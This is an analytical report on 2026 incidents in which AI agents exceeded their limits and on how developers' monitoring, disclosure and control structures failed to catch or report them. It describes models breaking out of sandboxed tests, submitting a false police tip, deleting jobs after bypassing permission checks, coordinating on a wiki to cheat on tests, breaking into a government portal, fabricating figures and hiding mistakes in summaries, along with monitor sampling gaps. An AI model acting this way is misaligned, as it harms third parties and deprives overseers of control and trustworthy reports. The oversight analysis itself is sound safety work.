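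Anthropic found the events in its transcripts, so they had been recorded. At least one transcript was explicit about the danger. The letter quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. The model then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Even a brief look at that passage should have prompted someone to check whether the environment was closed.

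So the failure was in examining what the models did. Anthropic says the evaluations ran without the classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful requests) or the monitoring it usually applies to prevent misuse. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents were in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Both accounts can be true, because monitoring for misuse by customers is separate from offline monitoring for misbehaviour by models. Even if the offline sampling was working as described, it had only about a 0.6% chance of selecting at least one of three incidents.

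According to thezvi, however, the evaluation gave the models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, so the faulty set-up was far more common than the break-ins, which were rare. A 0.2% sample of those runs is about 282, so a monitor may well have read some in which the agent was using the open connection. It would have had no reason to object unless someone had told it that the test was supposed to be sealed off. A firewall log or a single test connection could have exposed the mistake in April without anyone reading a transcript. For tests like these, checking the set-up before the first run seems more useful than raising the sampling rate.

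Anthropic did handle the last stage quickly, taking a week from the start of the review to public disclosure. It could do so because it still had the transcripts from April.

Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from another set of tests when it published its Risk Report, so its assessment relied on what the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, had told it. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times, mostly to see what the models could do with safeguards removed and internet access allowed. rud.is reports that in ten of the runs a model took action against real targets online. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that gives outside testers a model with its safeguards removed could require prompt access to the transcripts as a condition.

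### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

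The website treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated process and added a check for future tests. It told the police on 7 October. The department complained that a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident was "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, 2026).

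That complaint combines two delays, the 72 days Anthropic took to find the tip and the nine more it took to report it. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew before 28 September, so the first delay was a failure to detect the tip rather than to pass it on. Anthropic could later quote the model's message, so a record existed. Either no monitor checked the session, or a monitor checked it and did not flag it.

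The first explanation seems more likely, because a small model clicking through random web pages is very different from the coding agents that Anthropic monitored most closely. But wider sampling might not have helped, because a monitor could have read the whole session without flagging it. The monitors looked mainly for harm to the user, to Anthropic or to AI safety, whereas here the model deceived a third party and broke no explicit rule about forms. The review that began on 23 July, five days after the tip, did not help either, because it covered cybersecurity evaluations.

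The nine-day delay in telling the police is harder to understand. Anthropic needed some time to establish what had happened and whether there were similar cases. But until it spoke to the police, it could not know that the tip was in a spam folder rather than with a detective. A short call on the first day, with details to follow, would have taken little effort. Anthropic has since told the White House about the unintended actions it found, and reporter.gr says it plans to report new ones as it finds them. It also says it now has tools that automatically detect and block this kind of behaviour.

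### Work that left no record

Both late discoveries were possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. In another case from the Risk Report, Anthropic had no transcripts to review because it neither logged nor monitored the employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs.

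People noticed the deletion because jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent deleted them by mistake while trying to delete only its own, but it can't confirm this without a record. It now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. When the report came out, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all work on such clusters. That order of priorities is hard to defend, because a company that can't monitor everyone at once should start with the people who have access to its most sensitive machines.

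A single setting can also remove both a safeguard and the evidence that it is missing. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rate and converse with Anthropic's models worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. According to rud.is, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A marker intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the logging of flagged traffic.

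A count of flags would have shown zero for those eleven months, just as it would have if everyone had behaved well. Because Anthropic had stored the conversations separately from the flags, it could fill this gap in its oversight almost a year after it opened. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review what people had typed, and this flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62.

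### Risk reports as a route to decision-makers

Nearly everything above about the monitoring is public because Anthropic writes risk reports as part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, includes rules on when a report is due, how Anthropic may redact it and how outside reviewers get access.

The strongest argument for these reports is the information they have made public. The August report disclosed a model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use only internally, so outsiders had little chance of learning about it any other way. The report also revealed mistakes that monitoring of agents could not have found. For example, filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data had failed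 for several generations of models, partly because teams had misunderstood one another. thezvi had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after reading this one.

The reports also describe how Anthropic decided to use Model 2 widely inside the company. It first held a formal review and tried the model in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than one for a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. The period before wide use is a sensible time to intervene, because nobody depends on the model yet. But some participants were probably waiting to use it, and a short discussion favors them over anyone who needs time to check their doubts.

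A risk report is a slow way to warn decision-makers. The August report's formal cut-off was 15 July, a month before publication, though it included some later events. Its account of the monitoring was out of date 17 days after publication. An executive who has to stop a test tonight needs an alert, and so do directors whose legal duties depend on the information they receive. A periodic report suits questions that can wait a few weeks, such as whether a class of work needs better monitoring.

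The risk report's overall ratings are also less informative than its details. Anthropic raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, while maintaining that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the arguments, which take up much of the report, did not determine the rating. thezvi was less confident after reading it because he had expected a stronger case for low risk. rud.is thinks the incident write-ups are the useful part, and that seems right for a board. A director who reads that the traffic containing the incidents was sampled at 0.2% can ask about the sampling rate, while a rating of "low" gives them nothing to ask about.

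The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors and may request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report, and he would want it to next time. The three break-ins alone would have justified a request. The August report relies heavily on the claim that monitoring would reveal serious misalignment, and the company had just failed for three months to notice something much less subtle.

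### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

METR had reviewed Anthropic's earlier documents. In March, METR (2026) assessed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, of which it had received an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) assessed the section of the February risk report on the automation of research. It published two versions of each review, the second of which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. This suggests that the reviewers did more than comment on a finished document. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the reviewers thought before those changes.

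Reviewers can see evidence that a public report leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a non-public supplement that included Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. A board member could use such a list to request the same documents.

An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company for a time, with access like an employee's. METR (2026) describes an early example in its June progress report. One of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, though METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

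An evaluator with an employee's access can follow up on an answer, which the reader of a report can't do. If told that a monitor reads all traffic from common agent software, the evaluator could ask which teams use something else and look at a few of their sessions. But the assignment matters as much as the access. The METR researcher was there in February and March, before the first break-in, to test the monitoring software, and had no particular reason to check whether evaluation environments were closed to the internet. An evaluator with a longer stay and a free choice of what to inspect would have had a better chance of finding out.

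All of these arrangements face three objections, the first of which concerns money. Refusing fees, as METR did for the Hugging Face investigation, removes the most direct pressure on a reviewer, but the reviewer still needs future invitations, and METR had this in mind when it drafted that report. Funding from a common pool or a government would help only if the company also could not choose its reviewers or end their access when it disliked the results.

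Redaction is harder to avoid. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public report so that they would not end up in search engines or in the training data of future models. This is a good reason. Other redactions are more frustrating for readers. The report lists ten controls that protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft. According to rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In its February report, Anthropic redacted one whole appendix, including its title.

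A reviewer who has seen the full text can partly solve this by stating whether the missing passages matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, states that no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge its own omissions. The Trust had not asked for a review of the August report, so readers had no such assurance when it came out.

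The third problem is that there are too few reviewers. Between February and August 2026, METR assessed four companies, reviewed two Anthropic documents, tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and helped investigate OpenAI's agents. Each job took weeks and required people who understand both the models and the companies' systems. The May review covered only one section of one report. If every large developer gave evaluators inside access and published a long report twice a year, the same few specialists would be checking every company, and if they made a mistaken assumption, it could go unnoticed at all of them.

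AI models can do much of the reading, though they made serious errors when they did so in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic included Claude's own review in its August report, and according to thezvi, that review contained some of the same concerns as his own. Such a review is a useful extra check, but Claude is a product of the company under review and is closely related to the models whose behaviour is in question.

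Because outside reviewers have so little time, they should probably spend less of it on a report's overall argument and more on a few facts they can verify. They could choose a week, ask for a list of every job that used a frontier model, and compare it with the list of jobs a monitor read. A list of the jobs no monitor read would go to the executives who can extend the monitoring, with a copy to the Trust.

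## Two OpenAI incidents that outsiders learned of late

When an agent misbehaves on someone else's computers, the owners may not be able to protect themselves until the developer tells them. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. In two OpenAI incidents in 2026, the people affected waited much longer. Agents turned a German website into a message board, and OpenAI confirmed its role only after outside researchers had published an account of the incident. Another agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and OpenAI told the government 83 days later.

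As with the police tip, such a delay has two parts. Time to discovery runs from the event until someone at the developer recognises it, and time to notification runs from then until the affected party learns of it. Better monitoring shortens only the time to discovery, so a company could find every incident within an hour and still take months to tell the people affected.

### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a wiki for software developers that visitors can edit. It had been dormant for years when agents began posting there on 11 May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, compared with about 20 edits in the previous decade. Some of the agents were taking timed tests that required web searches, and they used the wiki to share answers and tips on cheating.

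The site's administrator began deleting the pages, which looked like spam. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the administrator removed about 100 pages a day for five days while the agents created about 400 a day. Agents replaced the front page nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. About half of the accounts had names that hinted at OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, so the names were weak evidence of whom to contact.

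Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, a group led by the Nightingale Collective, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their account on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

The earliest sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the problem is from 21 June, when SiliconANGLE reports visits to the wiki from OpenAI network addresses. The editing stopped the next day. Someone at the company may have noticed and intervened, or the tests may simply have ended. If an employee did intervene, OpenAI had known for almost 11 weeks when the researchers published.

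The evidence for August is stronger, but it comes from unnamed people. In a Reuters story carried in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some investigators wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's statement of 5 September, published two days earlier, left out what the company had known and when.

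Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had also been questioning OpenAI. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that its reply to his earlier questions mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" only in a footnote, without describing or counting them. The footnote may refer to events other than the wiki, such as the agents' first escapes from OpenAI's test network. One of Casar's questions was how often models had reached the internet without authorisation. OpenAI could have answered it fully without mentioning the wiki, because researchers believe the agents involved had permission to use the web. Casar was more likely to learn about the wiki from another question, about how often internal models had acted outside their authorised boundaries.

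### Why OpenAI did not disclose it

OpenAI has explained its reasoning more clearly than its timeline. In its full statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI distinguishes security incidents from misalignment. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, but it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards. OpenAI considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already published, so it saw no need to announce it separately.

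The way the case was classified therefore determined who would hear about it. A security procedure normally includes contacting the other party, but a research finding can wait for the next publication, which the administrator of an old German wiki is unlikely to read. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the activity as a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this based on its own analysis, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The administrator had to clean up the site in either case.

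OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, The Next Web objects that the company had signed an EU code with reporting deadlines for serious security breaches and serious harm, but concedes that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. OpenAI was therefore right that a gap existed for misbehaviour that causes neither a breach nor serious harm. Still, the gap doesn't explain OpenAI's silence, since the company needed no industry standard to write to the wiki's administrator.

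Earlier publication would also have helped people whom OpenAI had not yet identified as affected. Within hours of the researchers publishing their account, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, 12 more websites had been found, and Fortune (2026) quotes Byrd as saying that these pointed to activity before and after the period his group had first described.

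The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, then had to trace the agents' activity in its own records. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found unauthorised edits, almost all of them in test areas, and millions of automated requests. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its data. The agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Wikimedia's engineers dealt with that outage without knowing that OpenAI might be able to explain part of it.

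### The Medicare portal

During an evaluation on 18 June, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

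The table uses Australian dates, so the break-in is listed as early on 19 June. The figure of 84 days to notification counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of OpenAI's email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who is known to have had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, although OpenAI had a record of the session |
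| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Also Services Australia's cybersecurity staff, from 11 September |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Also Australia's signals intelligence agency and, from 17 September, the responsible minister's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and called it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*.

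The 54 days are an upper limit on the time to discovery, because OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August and may have found it earlier. More than half of that time had passed before OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack. Learning this prompted the review of old sessions that turned up the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using its models to examine about 50 petabytes of data. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it. But the discovery did not benefit the government until 29 days after OpenAI had documented it.

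### Four weeks inside OpenAI

Kwon gave the hearing two explanations. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that people had thought of the case "as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which explains why OpenAI wrote to a cybersecurity inbox rather than to a minister. He said it took four weeks because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected. It is unclear whether any senior executive knew of the breach before OpenAI sent the email.

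OpenAI had some reason to check first. It has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, and a mistaken warning would waste the recipient's time. Services Australia's staff needed several days and the help of penetration testers (specialists who try to break into systems to find weaknesses) to confirm what the email described. OpenAI would also have wanted to be sure that the agent had not seen patient records before telling a government so.

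But the agency could have acted on much less information. Once it knew which portal had a weakness, it could take that portal offline, which it did at 6 p.m. on 15 September. By then OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 34 days, during which anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. An early call would also have helped OpenAI establish the facts it was waiting for, because the agency had server logs. Its staff later used them to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email left out.

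Security was a reason to delay publication, because a public announcement in August could have led attackers to a portal that was still open. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. But none of this was a reason to delay a private warning to the agency that had to fix the portal.

Kwon conceded most of this. He apologised, called the response "not good enough" and said that OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner. When questioned by members, he agreed that it should also have gone directly to ministers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to keep them updated. OpenAI is also reviewing its agent tests back to November 2025.

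OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Its email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The agency seems to have judged, much as OpenAI did, that a break-in with limited technical damage was a matter for technical staff. The rating was a reasonable measure of damage to data but a poor guide to who needed to know, because a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system and the company had more such sessions to review.

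### The framework of 16 September

Eleven days after its statement on the wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to deployment. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that an incident can qualify without causing harm or forming part of a wider pattern. This low threshold is sensible because it includes near misses.

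Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, have no fixed timetable.

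Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the flagged cases and decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, also says technical staff make this decision. These staff can probably judge best what another developer would learn from a case, and letting them decide may ease the worry that lawyers will suppress awkward findings. However, they work for the company whose reputation is at stake, and some may have helped train the model.

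OpenAI released six cases with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which the company discovered several of them:

- On 9 August it found that an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, 27 of them in all.
- On 9 July it found models writing instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. This happened during training of the GPT-5.6 series.
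- On 25 May it found that a model had used an exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures in a California county. When the model still couldn't get the figures, it made some up.
- Also on 25 May, it found that a model had answered a question about large lakes correctly but then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source.

The remaining cases involved agents sharing information through channels that OpenAI had not approved. In April, for example, a group of agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files. One of them uploaded files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

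OpenAI published the August case 38 days after discovering it, the July case after 69 days and the two May cases after 114 days. If OpenAI meets its new target of twelve business days for simple cases, usually 16 calendar days, outsiders will hear about those cases much sooner. OpenAI will also publish some cases before it has fixed the behaviour, which removes a common reason for waiting.

CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's caveat that the six cases did not cover all known cases or show the full range of severity. A week earlier, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, had asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, citing an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. A few well-described cases can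 show other developers what to look for, but only a complete list would let an outsider judge whether the company is choosing the mild ones. CNA also notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

### Would the framework have brought earlier notice?

The wiki incident clearly falls within the framework because agents coordinated without approval. OpenAI left it out at the time mainly on the ground that it wasn't a security incident, a reason it could no longer use.

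How much earlier the public would have heard depends on when someone flagged the case. If an employee had flagged it on Monday 22 June, the day the editing stopped, OpenAI would have aimed to publish by about 9 July, even with a minor investigation. That was two days before the attack on Hugging Face. Preparing the publication might have led someone to connect the wiki with the message board that responders had found on OpenAI's server in late June. If officials learned of the wiki only in mid-August, say on the 14th, the target would have been 1 September, three days before the researchers published.

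Neither date would have been binding. The framework is voluntary, and because the wiki belonged to someone else, OpenAI could have put the case on the track that has no timetable. Cases that affect outsiders are the most likely to go on that track, so the firmest deadlines apply to cases where the fewest people are waiting to be told.

The framework would almost certainly not have made OpenAI disclose the Medicare breach sooner. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, which is meant particularly for complex cases involving third parties. A break-in at a foreign government's portal would surely have gone on that track too, so OpenAI could have followed the framework and still sent its email on 10 September or later. The framework also could not have shortened the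 54 days before that, because employees can only flag what they have noticed.

The Australian government ran into this problem. On 18 September, an employee in the responsible minister's office read about the new deadlines and asked Services Australia whether the breach fell under the six-day or the 12-day target, and whether OpenAI was going to publish it. The minister's staff needed to prepare for a public announcement, but the framework gave no date for one.

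The framework's deadlines are for publication, but people whose systems an agent has entered need a private warning first. On 6 October, Kwon described a practice much better suited to this, in which OpenAI will now notify affected parties even if it doesn't fully understand what happened, and work out the rest with them. He said that real-time monitoring had already allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. Had OpenAI warned Services Australia within 48 hours of documenting the Medicare breach, the agency would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. A written rule could require notification within 48 hours of discovery and name the person responsible. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

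People outside the company could also help it learn of incidents sooner. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. If the wiki's administrator had known whose agents were posting and where to write, OpenAI could have received a complaint during the first day of deletions. The framework lets any employee flag a case. A similar option for website owners would have helped in June, when the administrator was apparently the only person trying to stop the agents.

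## A hazard analysis of who is responsible for oversight

OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 incidents often leave it unclear who could have stopped a test or who was supposed to warn the people affected. In June, before any of those accounts appeared, four researchers had looked for this kind of information in AI companies' published safety documents and found several important oversight tasks with no named owner. Their workshop paper, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examines how people might lose the ability to limit, check, reverse or stop the changes made by coding agents inside an AI company in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers were Aurelio Carlucci of the University of Oxford, Jakub Kryś of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, and the independent researchers Sean Fillingham and James Walpole.

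### Three methods from other industries

Engineers have traditionally looked for the causes of accidents by asking which part could fail. This misses accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its landing legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software processed the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

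Oversight can fail in a similar way when a monitor correctly flags a session an hour after a reviewer, following the rules, has approved the agent's code. Carlucci and colleagues therefore chose methods that examine how people, programs and rules affect one another. They decided against calculating probabilities because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

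*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduced Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding hazards before engineers build anything. The analyst starts with a concept of operations, a document describing how a system is supposed to run. From it, the analyst lists who controls what and what information each controller receives, and records anything the document leaves out as a finding.

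Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a command could cause harm, including when someone gives it too late or not at all. Leveson and Thomas, who are promoting their own method, claim that in comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more. Simon Mylius had already applied STPA to AI developers in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). According to Carlucci and colleagues, that paper concentrated on the loss of intellectual property.

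An analyst using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for places where several small, ordinary variations in how people and machines do their work could combine into a serious problem. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), a guide from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, illustrates such variation with the example of making coffee. A slightly misplaced filter may collapse when someone adds the coffee, but usually the person notices and straightens it.

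### A developer assembled from public documents

No AI company publishes a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer. They used the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and laws in California and the EU. They assumed the developer follows practices universal in the industry. Where the sources did not specify who was responsible for something, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

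The resulting model has 15 controllers, meaning people, teams or programs that can approve, block, investigate or change something. Five are AI systems, such as monitors and an automated code reviewer. Four are technical controls, such as the sandbox, and six are human roles. The researchers list 21 actions, each with its controller and the feedback the controller receives. Eight of these matter most for decisions about oversight.

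| Action | Who takes it | Feedback they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Review a small share of flagged sessions | A small audit team | Summaries from the monitoring system |
| Investigate incidents and choose a response | The incident response team | Employees' reports and cases from the audit team |
| Authorise or restrict models' capabilities, training and scope of use | An executive safety officer | None specified |
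| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | The executive safety officer | None specified |
| Maintain the rules on what a model may access | Nobody named | None specified |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | Nobody named | None specified |
| Pause, restrict or replace a model in use | Nobody named | None specified |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Nobody named | The incident itself |

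### Tasks with no named owner

Four of the 21 actions have no named owner. The documents cover technical controls much more fully, including a sandbox, access limits, lists of permitted commands and automated security tests, but they also don't specify who decides what each of these should allow. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that 50 reasonable exceptions have together given an agent access to almost everything.

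The missing feedback is just as important. The executive safety officer makes two of the largest decisions in the model, but the documents do not specify what information the officer gets about the results. An officer who approves an AI model for temporary use but never sees what the monitors find has no good basis for changing that decision.

Carlucci and colleagues also point out that the officer can allow temporary use, but no one has matching authority to revoke it. The officer can also restrict how widely the company uses its models, which weakens the contrast a little. Still, the documents name nobody who would withdraw a model already in use if people lost confidence in it, a situation in which delay could do the most harm.

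The researchers acknowledge that a role missing from public documents may well exist inside the company. They find the gap more serious for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because these correspond to legal duties in California that outsiders should be able to verify. However, the researchers do not cite Anthropic's separate compliance framework for the Californian law, which might say who is responsible for them. They also used version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Since version 3.2, which Anthropic dates to 29 April 2026, the policy has required regular briefings for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it now documents at least one way for information to reach people with authority.

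Combining several companies into one generic developer could also hide gaps. If Anthropic names a person for a task and OpenAI does not, the generic developer still has an owner for that task. Any single company's documents may therefore leave more than four tasks without an owner.

There is some later evidence that the problem goes beyond the documents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned a protocol to clarify who may stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that not everyone knew. A developer could fix the public part of the problem by publishing which job title is responsible for each task and which covers it at night, and this would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The overseeing board that Stix and colleagues proposed could take on some of these tasks, but a board that meets occasionally can't be responsible for stopping an agent at night.

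### Stopping an agent, step by step

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a simplified model of the developer, consisting of a safety and security team, a software engineer, an agent and the company's code. One command they analysed is the safety team's order to shut down a single running copy of the agent.

1. **Define what must not happen.** The company could lose control of its own code and infrastructure. One condition that makes this possible is a mismatch between the safeguards and the abilities of the model in use.
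2. **Map the commands and the feedback.** The safety team can stop the agent, but it depends on information about what the agent is doing. From this it forms a picture of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date.
3. **Ask how the command could be unsafe.** The team might fail to stop an agent that is producing dangerous output. It might stop one that is working normally, or stop the right one after the harmful output already exists. STPA also asks whether a command could end too soon or last too long, but the researchers list no such case here, presumably because ending a session is a single act.
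4. **Find the causes.** For all the commands together, an AI model drafted about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked. A second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

The last step follows Thomas (2024) in separating causes into four groups. The team may have good information but decide badly or too slowly, for example because it needs an approval that takes hours. The information may be late, wrong or lost among routine alerts. The command may not get through, perhaps because another team has to pass it on. Or the agent may stop as ordered, but only after automated systems have used its harmful output.

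Each cause needs a different remedy. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, helps when a command is slow to take effect, but not when people are slow to give it, as they were in September. A developer that measures only the total delay could easily spend money on reducing the wrong part.

The method also produces requirements for the period after a stop. If a model has operated beyond what its safeguards could handle and caused a loss, the developer must audit everything the model did in that time. The developer may resume only after testing the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown. Under these requirements, OpenAI would have had to review the agents' earlier sessions before restarting its tests on 7 July, and the leaders responsible would probably have learned about the message board.

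Withdrawing a whole model from internal use is harder to analyse. The analyst would be unable to complete the second step, because the documents name nobody who can give the order. The question about commands that end too soon would also matter much more, since a withdrawal lasts for some time and colleagues who rely on the model will want it back. Restoring access before anyone has tested the repair would be unsafe even if the withdrawal had been quick and correct.

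Several of the 35 types fit the incidents that came to light later. In one type, a controller sees accurately what is happening but does not recognise it as a kind of harm. The on-call staff did much the same in June, when they saw agents exchanging messages and let the test continue. This supports using the list in planning, but it is weak evidence that the method can predict incidents, because the types are so broad that almost any failure would fit at least one.

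### How sound procedures weaken

In the FRAM part of the paper, Carlucci and colleagues assume that the developer has all the right controls and examine how those controls could get worse through everyday use. They divide the work into six functions. An engineer sets a task, an agent writes the code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team checks the session. The other two functions are providing computers and setting the rules for everyone else.

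A change in the rules can weaken all the checks at once. Staff add exceptions to an agent's permissions because the normal restrictions slow down their work. They remove a monitoring rule because it has never caught a real problem. The number of changes grows while the review requirements stay the same, so each change gets less attention. Each of these decisions may be sensible on its own, but they come from the same pressures and all reduce the margin of safety.

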